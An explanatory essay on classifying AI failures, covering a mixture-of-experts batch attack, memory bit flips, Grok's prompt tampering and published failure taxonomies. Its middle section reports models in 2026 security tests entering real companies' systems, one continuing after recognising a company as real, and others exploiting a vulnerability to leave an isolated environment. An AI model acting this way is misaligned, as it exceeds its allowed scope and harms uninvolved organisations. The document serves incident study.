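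The proposed explanation for the copying failure is that a model keeps its place by searching the original for a passage like the one it has just copied. In a repetitive text, several passages match, and the model may continue from the wrong one. Training Qwen3-8B on copying didn't cure the failure, but models with a new position encoding, which arranges text in rows and columns, copied much better. That suggests an architectural fault, but a different one from the fault behind the "poem" failure. Someone who assumes that attention sinks cause any failure on a repetitive prompt could therefore repair the wrong part of the network.

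### Sharing a server with strangers

Many large language models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active at a time.

If most of the tokens in a batch go to the same expert, that expert becomes a bottleneck. Some implementations therefore limit how many tokens each expert accepts. With *n* experts, *k* of them per token and *N* tokens in the batch, an even split would give every expert *kN*/*n* tokens. Designers multiply this by a slack factor *C*:

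$$\text{limit} = C \, \frac{kN}{n}$$

Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to another expert. A batch usually contains several people's requests, so one person's request can affect another person's answer.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated this on Mixtral in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. They put a request to solve 1 + 1 in a batch with seven other requests of the same length. An even split of the batch's 96 tokens would have given each expert 24, and they set the limit at 38 per expert. They then changed the other seven requests to fill one expert to its limit, which left out a token from the 1 + 1 request. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

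The demonstration was deliberately artificial. Hayes and colleagues controlled all seven other requests and put the target last in the batch. The model's initial prediction was also uncertain, with a probability of only 25.9% for 2 and about 20% for 1. The attack failed when the target came first or when each expert could accept at least half the batch. Most importantly, Mixtral has no capacity limit by default and was immune until they added one.

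The trigger here is the rest of the batch, and the internal fault is a capacity limit combined with routing that depends on other people's tokens. The error is a skipped expert, and the consequence is a changed answer. A rush of similar requests from honest customers could also fill an expert, so this can happen without an attacker. Engineers can diagnose the fault by running the failing request alone, or by running it twice in batches with different orders, as Hayes and colleagues suggest for sensitive requests. A large difference between the answers is a reason to examine the routing.

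Some current designs would still allow one user's request to affect another's answer. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes capacity limits to stop busy experts from slowing down the others. One version drops the tokens with the lowest router scores, so a token's place no longer depends on its order in the batch, but it still depends on which other tokens compete for the same expert. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token a few experts of its own, then adds others that the rest of the batch is already using. DeepSeek, by contrast, stated in its V3 technical report that the model drops no tokens while serving users. Companies with closed models rarely publish such details, so their customers can't easily tell whether those models have this weakness.

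Removing the limit stops the attack completely but wastes computing power. A larger limit or a random batch order makes interference less likely without ruling it out.

### A changed bit in memory

Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, one of the causes of silent data corruption. The damage depends on which bit it is. In a common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.02 changes by less than 1% if the last bit flips. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the weight is multiplied by

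$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

The trigger is the particle, the internal fault is memory without enough protection, the error is the wrong weight, and the consequence may range from no visible change to garbled text.

People can also cause memory errors deliberately. As with poisoned data, operators can't tell from the weights whether the error was deliberate. Either way, the immediate repair is to reload the weights from a verified copy and improve the protection. If operators suspect an attack, they also need to find out how the attacker got access to the machine.

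### Safety tests that reached real companies

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. In most of these cases, no outsider attacked the AI system. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find hidden information. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, provided the environments.

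Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which the model had broken into real systems, so the faults had usually stayed dormant.

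Google confirmed similar incidents in September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular had named a fictional company without noticing that the name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake.

| Model | What it did | After signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | entered one company's systems and reached several hundred rows of real data | identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but continued |
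| Claude Mythos 5, one run | published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems | reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal Anthropic model, one run | scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems | stopped |
| Gemini, three runs | entered three companies' systems | stopped, according to Google |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 came close to the right conclusion when it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

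Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it says the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also writes that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what Anthropic wants, regardless of what the model believed about its environment, and plans more training on this.

Google attributes even less of the cause to the model. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Google saw no misalignment, and no need for public disclosure, because Gemini's safety mechanisms ultimately stopped it. Stopping presumably limited the harm, but according to Xinhua, the model had already gained access to protected systems, so the mechanisms did not prevent the breach.

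Meta has given a narrower defence, denying that its model had escaped a secure test or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That may well be true, but the denial doesn't cover what the model did when it reached somebody else's systems.

Press accounts have tended to put more of the responsibility on the models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, writes that the models "broke out" of the test, and Moon's (2026) headline is *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. "Broke out" and "escaped" suggest that the models overcame a barrier, whereas Anthropic describes an open path. The words better fit another case described in Anthropic's post, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown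 vulnerability to leave an isolated environment before they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ETV Bharat also writes that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop after realising that it had reached real companies, which is true of Opus 4.7 but not of the internal model.

In an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the breaches to a malfunction "due to misconfiguration of test environments". The monitor's text is machine-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

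The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why one model continued after identifying a real company while another stopped. Training could account for that difference, but so could the scenarios, which were not the same. Anthropic warns against treating the three incidents as a controlled comparison. Researchers could test how much the difference depends on the model by putting each model in a sealed copy of the same scenario, with the same signs that the target is real, and counting how many stop.

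Changing the prompt's wording is also worth testing. Anthropic thinks the breaches would probably not have happened if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. If so, that omission was part of the fault, along with the open connection.

The companies whose systems the models entered would instead describe Claude or Gemini as an external fault that got in through a weakness in their own systems. One of these companies could reasonably log the incident as an attack, although no person intended one.

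### Changes around Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also blamed changes around the model for two incidents in 2025. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced that somebody had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, bypassing the usual review, to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

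In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had been live for 16 hours. The company described the update as independent of the underlying language model. The instructions told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment.

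The explanation for May is that an employee bypassed a review process that one person could get around and deliberately added an unwanted instruction to the prompt, which led to the posts. This is convincing because a fault in the weights would be very unlikely to make a chatbot start raising one subject everywhere on a particular day.

The explanation for July is less complete. Removing the lines may have been enough to stop the posts, but the lines asked for bluntness and a matching tone, not for praise of Hitler. Extremist posts by users triggered the failure, the instructions made Grok imitate them, and its safety training didn't prevent this. Developers can test another model under the same instructions in an afternoon, and if it refused to write such posts, part of the fault would lie in Grok's training.

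Both incidents also point to weak checks on changes to the bot. After the May incident, xAI promised stricter review of changes to the prompt, but the July update went live less than two months later.

### A record for incidents

A short record can list the trigger, the intent and the internal fault separately, so that a firm conclusion about one doesn't hide uncertainty about another.

| Field | What to enter |
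|---|---|
| Trigger | the input or condition that set off the failure, and its source |
| Intent | malicious, not malicious or unknown |
| Internal fault | the weakness, and the part of the system that contains it; list each fault if there are several |
| Evidence | the tests and records that support the entries above |
| Confidence | high, medium or low, separately for the trigger, the intent and each fault |
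| Repair | what people changed, whether the failure stopped, and any side effects |

Investigators should enter "unknown" for intent until they have evidence about a person. They should also name the test that supports each internal fault they record, because a plausible mechanism is easy to mistake for a confirmed one. Here is the record for the repeated-word failure in Llama models and for the four runs of Claude Opus 4.7.

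| Field | Repeated words | Opus 4.7 in a real company's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a long run of one token in the prompt | the model had trouble reaching its practice target, whose name matched a real domain |
| Intent | not malicious in the experiments; unknown for a new case | not malicious |
| Internal fault | model architecture and weights: a run of tokens looks like a first token | system design: open internet access and no limits in the prompt; weights: the model continued after identifying a real company |
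| Evidence | switching off the sink neurons shrank the enlarged vectors in four models | Anthropic's review of the four runs; no controlled comparison of models |
| Confidence | trigger high; fault high for the sinks, low for leaked training text | trigger and intent high; system design high; weights medium |
| Repair | a patch that stopped the drift in examples; small changes in benchmark scores | Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and planned closer monitoring; Irregular reports that it has fixed the known issues |

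The Opus 4.7 record lists faults that different organisations have to repair. Irregular and Anthropic can close the connection and rewrite the prompt before the next test. Only Anthropic can train the model to stop when it recognises a real company, and it would need to confirm the result in a sealed environment.

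## Deciding what a taxonomy covers and how it records the rest

An organisation with a few hundred incident records needs a way to sort them, and it has to decide which failures the scheme should cover. Most published taxonomies cover a narrow class of failures, such as attacks or breakdowns between cooperating agents. There are good reasons to limit the scope this way, even though a taxonomy of every AI failure sounds the most useful.

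The entries in a taxonomy should all be based on the same criterion. The list "design, hardware, data, attack" mixes where a fault is with who triggered it. The 2004 fault framework keeps such criteria separate but ends up with 31 combinations, whereas a taxonomy with a narrower subject can use one criterion and keep its list short.

A narrow taxonomy can also serve one group of people. For example, engineers who maintain an agent's tools and permissions can act on faults in those, but they can do nothing about a defective chip in somebody else's data centre, so an entry for it only makes their list longer.

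The evidence for the entries should be comparable too, and this is hard to achieve when accidents and attacks share a list.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Suppose a fault becomes active on one input in a million, and a service receives 10 million requests from people who know nothing about the fault. The expected number of failures is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

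The actual number will usually be between 4 and 17. A developer who tested 100,000 random inputs before release would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

An attacker who knows which input triggers the failure can cause it every time. If they send it 1,000 times, the service fails 1,000 times, although the fault is the same one behind the ten failures that happened without an attack. An analyst who put both counts in one table would report that attacks caused 99% of the failures. If the attacker had stopped after five attempts, the figure would have been 33%. The percentage depends on how many times the attacker sent the input, so an analyst can learn almost nothing about the system from it.

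A useful measure of accidents is the number of failures per request over a stated range of inputs. For attacks, investigators need to know how much work it takes to find a harmful input and how often that input succeeds. Random testing can't measure that work. For example, a harmful input that takes about a million random guesses to find, on average, might take an afternoon for somebody who can read the code. This difference is a reason to count accidents and attacks separately, but attacks still deserve attention because the same repair may stop both.

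### Taxonomies that divide failures by intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues' 2019 taxonomy divides failures into 11 intentional and 6 unintentional kinds, and lists Tay under poisoning. They wrote for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, and intent is a sensible first division for lawyers. They revised an early version after consulting teams at Microsoft, 23 outside partners and several governments. They also note whether each kind of attack breaks an access rule in the traditional sense, and 7 of the 11 don't.

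The division is less helpful to an engineer looking for a fault. The intentional list includes small changes to an image that make a model misread it, and the unintentional list includes noise or tilting that does the same, so one weakness in an image classifier can have two entries. An ordinary bug may not be listed at all, because Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", and a server that drops the most probable token doesn't produce a formally correct outcome. The taxonomy includes buffer overflows, but only as something an attacker exploits.

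Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* for NIST, the US standards institute. They classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They acknowledge that design flaws also cause failures when nobody is attacking, but put those flaws out of scope. That seems right for this scheme, because three of its five dimensions describe the attacker, and an accident such as a cosmic ray strike has no attacker.

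Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy of failures in AI agents covers both accidents and attacks. It separates *security* failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from *safety* failures, which often harm users or society. It divides failures by their consequences, so an attack that made an agent serve some customers worse than others could go under either category.

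Microsoft's June 2026 revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, adds seven categories. Six describe something an attacker does. The seventh, in which an agent reveals how it works, matters mainly because it helps attackers. This emphasis is probably due to the evidence, which came from a year of *red teaming*, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming tested the first version, which was largely a forecast, and Microsoft reports that it confirmed some predictions and falsified others. But it is a poor way to find accidents. Red teamers most consistently exploited the step at which a person approves the agent's actions, for instance by tiring that person out with requests. An agent could also tire people out by accident if it asked for approval too often, and red teaming would be unlikely to record it.

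One of Microsoft's new categories is called Goal Hijacking, the same name Cisco uses for the category that merges prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only Microsoft's definition requires adversarial instructions, so the two totals can't be meaningfully added or compared.

### Taxonomies that divide failures by place or behaviour

Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts 15 kinds of failure by where they arise in an application: in the model's reasoning, in its input, or in the software that acts on its output. Vinay describes prompt injection as intentional manipulation but groups it with ambiguous prompts, which is consistent because both problems arrive in the prompt. This grouping doesn't help much in choosing a repair, because asking users what they mean can clarify an ambiguous request but won't stop an injection.

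Vinay concludes that all these breakdowns are failures of systems, not models. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the first group, which Vinay defines as errors that arise inside the model even when the prompt is correct.

In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) also classify security vulnerabilities by location, assigning 13 kinds to four layers of an agent: perception, "brain", action and interaction with other agents. They stress that weak isolation lets a problem in one layer spread to others. For example, an injected instruction can enter through perception, change the plan and lead to a harmful tool call. A record with room for only one layer would leave out either the entry point or the harm.

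Of the 85 papers reviewed, 66% concern perception and only four (4.7%) concern action. These figures count published papers, and the share of real incidents in each layer could be quite different.

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied bugs in open-source software for building and running agents. They listed faults, symptoms and root causes separately, then looked for ones that often occur together. For example, failed login requests often go with code that mishandles expired credentials. An engineer who knows only the symptom can use such a link to decide what to check first, though it doesn't prove the cause in a new case. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was data in a different format from the one the receiving program expected. With a sample of 385, chance could move that figure by about 4.5 percentage points either way.

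Other taxonomies start from what agents do. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in teams of cooperating agents. Its three categories are system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. The most common design issue, at 15.7%, is an agent repeating steps. Cemri and colleagues limited MAST to patterns that better system design could improve, and they don't claim it is complete.

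*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that work for different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, and leaves out general flaws of language models. A deal that is bad for the buyer may be good for the seller, so the paper evaluates each agent against the interests of the party it represents.

One study of more than 2,500 runs found no agent that went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. This weakness is the same whether the other agent lied or made a mistake. The study also points out that, without logs of what each agent had, an outsider can't tell whether an agent that falsely said a document was missing was being deliberately deceptive. A taxonomy that divided these cases by intent first would leave many of them unsorted, even when the fault was obvious.

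Jeong (2026) argues in *M-CARE* for classifying failures by mechanism instead of symptom. Two models may both invent facts, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its system prompt pressed it to answer even when unsure. They need different repairs, so labeling both "hallucination" is not much use. But investigators usually learn the mechanism last, if at all. By Jeong's own grading, a controlled experiment supports only one of the 20 cases in *M-CARE*, and no case has been independently replicated.

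| Taxonomy | What it covers | Size | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | attacks and accidents in machine learning | 17 kinds | research literature, consultation with users |
| Vassilev and colleagues | attacks only | 13 attacks on generative AI | research literature, expert advice |
| Microsoft, revised version | attacks on agents and accidents | 7 new categories | a year of red teaming |
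| Vinay | language-model applications | 15 kinds | research literature |
| Hossain and colleagues | security of agents | 13 kinds | 85 papers, chosen from 743 |
| Shah and colleagues | bugs in agent software | 34 kinds | 385 faults, sampled from 13,602 reports and code changes |
| Cemri and colleagues | teams of cooperating agents | 14 kinds | 150 runs, then 1,642 labelled runs |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | agents working for different parties | 20 kinds | over 2,500 runs |
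| Jeong | abnormal behaviour of models | 5 categories | 20 cases |

The sizes say little about how thorough each taxonomy is, because a kind of failure in one may correspond to several in another.

### How car makers divide the same problem

The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions, inadequate functions and attacks. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's safety-related electronics (CSA Group). Its first edition expressly excluded how well a system performs when it is working normally (ISO, 2011).

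That exclusion became a problem as cars began to rely on cameras and other sensors to interpret the road. A braking system may misjudge a scene even when every part works as designed. ISO (2022) introduced ISO 21448 for hazards in systems without the faults covered by ISO 26262. BSI, the British standards body, describes these hazards as the result of "performance limitations" or of the intended function itself.

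ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats. Attacks have a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. LDRA, a vendor of software-testing tools, describes it as the security counterpart of ISO 26262 and notes that a UN regulation on vehicle approval cites it.

The table applies this division to a car that fails to stop at a stop sign.

| Why the car didn't stop | Natural home |
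|---|---|
| a damaged chip corrupted the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| the software worked as designed but couldn't recognise the sign in low sun | ISO 21448 |
| an intruder entered the car's network and disabled the brakes | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| somebody put stickers on the sign to make the software misread it | unclear |

The person with the stickers acts maliciously but never touches the car's computers. They exploit a performance limitation, and if ordinary graffiti had the same effect, the case would clearly belong under ISO 21448. Bad training data is also hard to place. If a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users because the developers had too few pictures of them, one engineer may see a development mistake, which suggests ISO 26262, and another may see an inadequate function, which suggests ISO 21448.

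Still, ISO 21448 names the standard that covers malfunctions, so an engineer who finds a damaged chip while looking for a performance limitation knows which standard to use. For the stickers, the safety and security teams have to agree who will handle the case, or each may assume the other is handling it.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers both accidents and attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fourth paragraph concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Its fifth concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The examples there include data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "model flaws". Model flaws are an odd item in a list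 of attacks because they are internal faults, not something an attacker does.

Since both paragraphs apply to the same provider, a company can't escape the article by reclassifying an attack as an accident. It is less clear which paragraph applies when an employee changes a system's prompt without permission, as somebody did with Grok, because the employee may not be a third party. If that happened in a high-risk system, lawyers could argue that the fourth paragraph applies instead, because the fault arose from contact with a person. That argument would be harder to make if attacks and accidents were in separate laws enforced by different authorities.

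### What a narrow scope costs

Some failures fall outside every scheme an organisation uses. Anthropic's compiler bug of 2025 had no attacker, so NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover it. It didn't produce a formally correct result, so it doesn't fit the 2019 taxonomy's category of unintentional failures. A better arrangement of agents would not have prevented it, so it doesn't fit naturally in MAST either. A company that used all three schemes could have had weeks of bad answers and no category to record them under.

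Other failures get counted twice. If a security team logs 50 incidents, a reliability team logs 60, and 25 of them are in both logs, the company has had

$$50 + 60 - 25 = 85$$

incidents and not 110. Nobody can make this correction unless both teams use the same incident numbers.

Double counting can also happen inside one taxonomy. NIST's index for generative AI has 20 entries for 13 attacks, because it lists some attacks under every kind of harm they can do. Prompt injection appears under four headings with the same identifier each time, so a careful reader can count it once. In the index for predictive AI, model poisoning has a different identifier under each of its three headings, which makes the repetition easier to miss.

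*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact. This is more accurate than forcing a single label, but the percentages for the labels can then add up to more than 100, so they can't be read as shares of a whole.

A narrow scope can also influence the conclusion about causes. Cemri and colleagues report that the failures in MAST often stem from system design and not just from the limits of language models. They had chosen to look for patterns that better design could improve, which partly explains this result. They have stronger evidence from a repair to ChatDev, a simulated software company made up of agents. One agent was ending conversations without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive, and giving the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% increase in task success.

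Shah and colleagues' method also over-represents certain causes. They paired closed bug reports with the code changes that developers had accepted as repairs, and excluded reports that nobody could reproduce. Seeing what fixed each fault gives them good evidence about it. But a temporary hardware error or a flaw in the weights of a rented model rarely leads to a change in the agent's own code, so such faults will be rare in the sample even if they are common in use. The 28.0% for mismatched data is best understood as a share of the faults that developers repaired in code.

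### Testing a taxonomy

One simple test of a taxonomy's coverage is to apply it to failures its designers never saw and count those that don't fit. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures of forecasting agents to the MAST taxonomy. Two fitted well, but the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint, didn't clearly match any single entry. Three cases are far too few to estimate how much MAST misses, but the third shows what kind of entry might be missing.

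People using the taxonomy should also give the same failure the same label. Simple percentages of agreement can mislead here. If a kind of failure is rare, two raters who answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never read the records. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of judgements on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

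The correction can be large. Cemri and colleagues had a language model label runs that people had already labelled, and the two agreed on 94% of judgements. Hossain and colleagues had a second person classify a sample of 15 papers by vulnerability, also with 94% agreement. The kappas were 0.77 and 0.88. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 74% in the first comparison and 50% in the second:

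$$\frac{0.94 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} \approx 0.77 \qquad \frac{0.94 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.88$$

(With one label per paper, 15 papers could give 93% or 100% agreement but not 94%, so Hossain and colleagues presumably compared several judgements per paper.)

MAST's best-known figure is a kappa of 0.88 for agreement among three human experts. They each labelled five runs independently, compared results, and changed the definitions where they had disagreed. They did this three times, with different runs, and spent about ten hours settling disagreements. The figure is the average for the final rounds. People who have worked out the definitions together can therefore apply them consistently, but a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. A later round on two systems not used to develop MAST gave a kappa of 0.79, which is probably a better guide to how the taxonomy performs on new material.

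Discussion can greatly increase agreement between raters. When two members of Shah's team independently judged which software projects counted as agent software, their kappa was 0.32. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria, it was 0.83. These figures measure agreement on which projects to include, not on how to label faults, but they show why a taxonomy's users need to know whether a kappa was calculated before or after such a discussion.

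Automatic labelling adds its own errors. In a trial against human labels, the language model that labelled MAST's 1,642 runs missed 23% of the labels people had given, and about 17% of the labels it gave did not match theirs. MAST's percentages for each kind of failure are subject to these errors. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models given the same answers and definitions of failure still disagreed about the detailed causes.

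Raters can agree perfectly on a wrong label. If they see only a transcript, they may all blame the same agent for a crash caused by the provider's content filter, an error that appears in the Who&When benchmark's labels. Raters also agree more easily on a symptom, such as a repeated step, than on its cause, so a taxonomy of causes needs a kappa measured on the causes themselves.

Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners how relevant each kind of fault was to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% of respondents said that the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. Others said it lacked entries for errors of meaning and for coordination between agents. The survey is good evidence that developers recognise the categories, but it didn't test whether the categories help them repair faults.

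To test whether a label identifies the right repair, researchers could apply the repair it suggests to failures with that label and to failures with other labels, then check whether it stops the first group more often. A scheme could have a high kappa, meaning that people agree on the labels far more than chance would predict, and still fail this test. For example, people could sort incidents by day of the week with perfect agreement, but the day wouldn't tell them which repair to use.

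### A model scope statement

A taxonomy of architectural failures can leave out attacks as a class and still record every attack that exploited a design fault.

1. This taxonomy classifies failures with at least one fault in the model architecture or the system design. Each entry specifies which of the two.
2. Attacks are not a class. If an attack set off a failure, the investigator records it as the trigger and enters the intent as malicious. The intent never changes the class.
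3. A design fault is "confirmed" if changing the design lowers the failure rate while the training data, the serving stack and the inputs stay the same, and the system still does its job. Until then it is "suspected".
4. Faults in the training data, training objective, weights, serving stack or hardware are outside the taxonomy. The investigator still records where each one is and who can repair it, including any that occur together with a design fault.
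5. Each incident counts once, however many faults it has. Published totals also give the number of incidents outside the taxonomy and the number with no known fault.
6. Rates for accidents state the range of inputs, and rates for attacks state the number of attempts. Nobody adds the two together.

The second rule builds on the incident record, which already lists trigger, intent and internal fault separately. The table applies the statement to a prompt injection and to Anthropic's compiler bug, each with and without an attacker. The compiler bug case with an attacker is hypothetical.

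| Case | Trigger | Intent | Internal fault | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant reads a web page and e-mails a stranger | an instruction hidden in the page | malicious | system design: untrusted text can determine which tools the assistant uses | classified |
| The same assistant e-mails a stranger after reading a page of sample office tasks | an exercise in plain view | not malicious | the same | classified in the same way |
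| The compiler bug discards the most probable token | certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests | not malicious | serving stack | recorded as outside the taxonomy |
| Somebody sends bursts of requests to set off the compiler bug | the same conditions, produced on purpose | malicious | serving stack | recorded as outside the taxonomy |

The injection is fairly easy to classify because a design change has been tested against such attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL stopped nearly all of them with the models unchanged. But the third rule also requires the system to keep doing its job, and CaMeL made the agents noticeably less capable, so some people would say the system fails that requirement. Investigators should therefore decide before the test how much loss of capability they will accept. Otherwise, they could choose a limit that gives the answer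 they want.

GPT-5.5 resisted the same attacks without CaMeL, so the training of the more vulnerable models probably contributed too, although the models may also differ in architecture. Under the fourth rule, the investigator can record a suspected fault in the weights alongside the design fault. The incident stays in the taxonomy and still counts as one incident.

The compiler bug falls outside the taxonomy because the workaround that had been hiding it was in the software that picks the next token, which is part of the serving stack and not of the system design. Engineers chose to remove that workaround, but their choice doesn't bring the bug into the taxonomy. The bug stays outside even if an attacker triggers it. Under a scope like NIST's, the same bug would be out of scope while only ordinary traffic triggered it, but could come into scope once someone exploited it.

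Until Anthropic's engineers found the bug, the fifth rule would have placed the incident among those with no known fault. A sudden rise in the number of such incidents would have been a useful warning. If the company had published only the failures it could classify, its totals would have shown nothing unusual while customers were getting worse answers.
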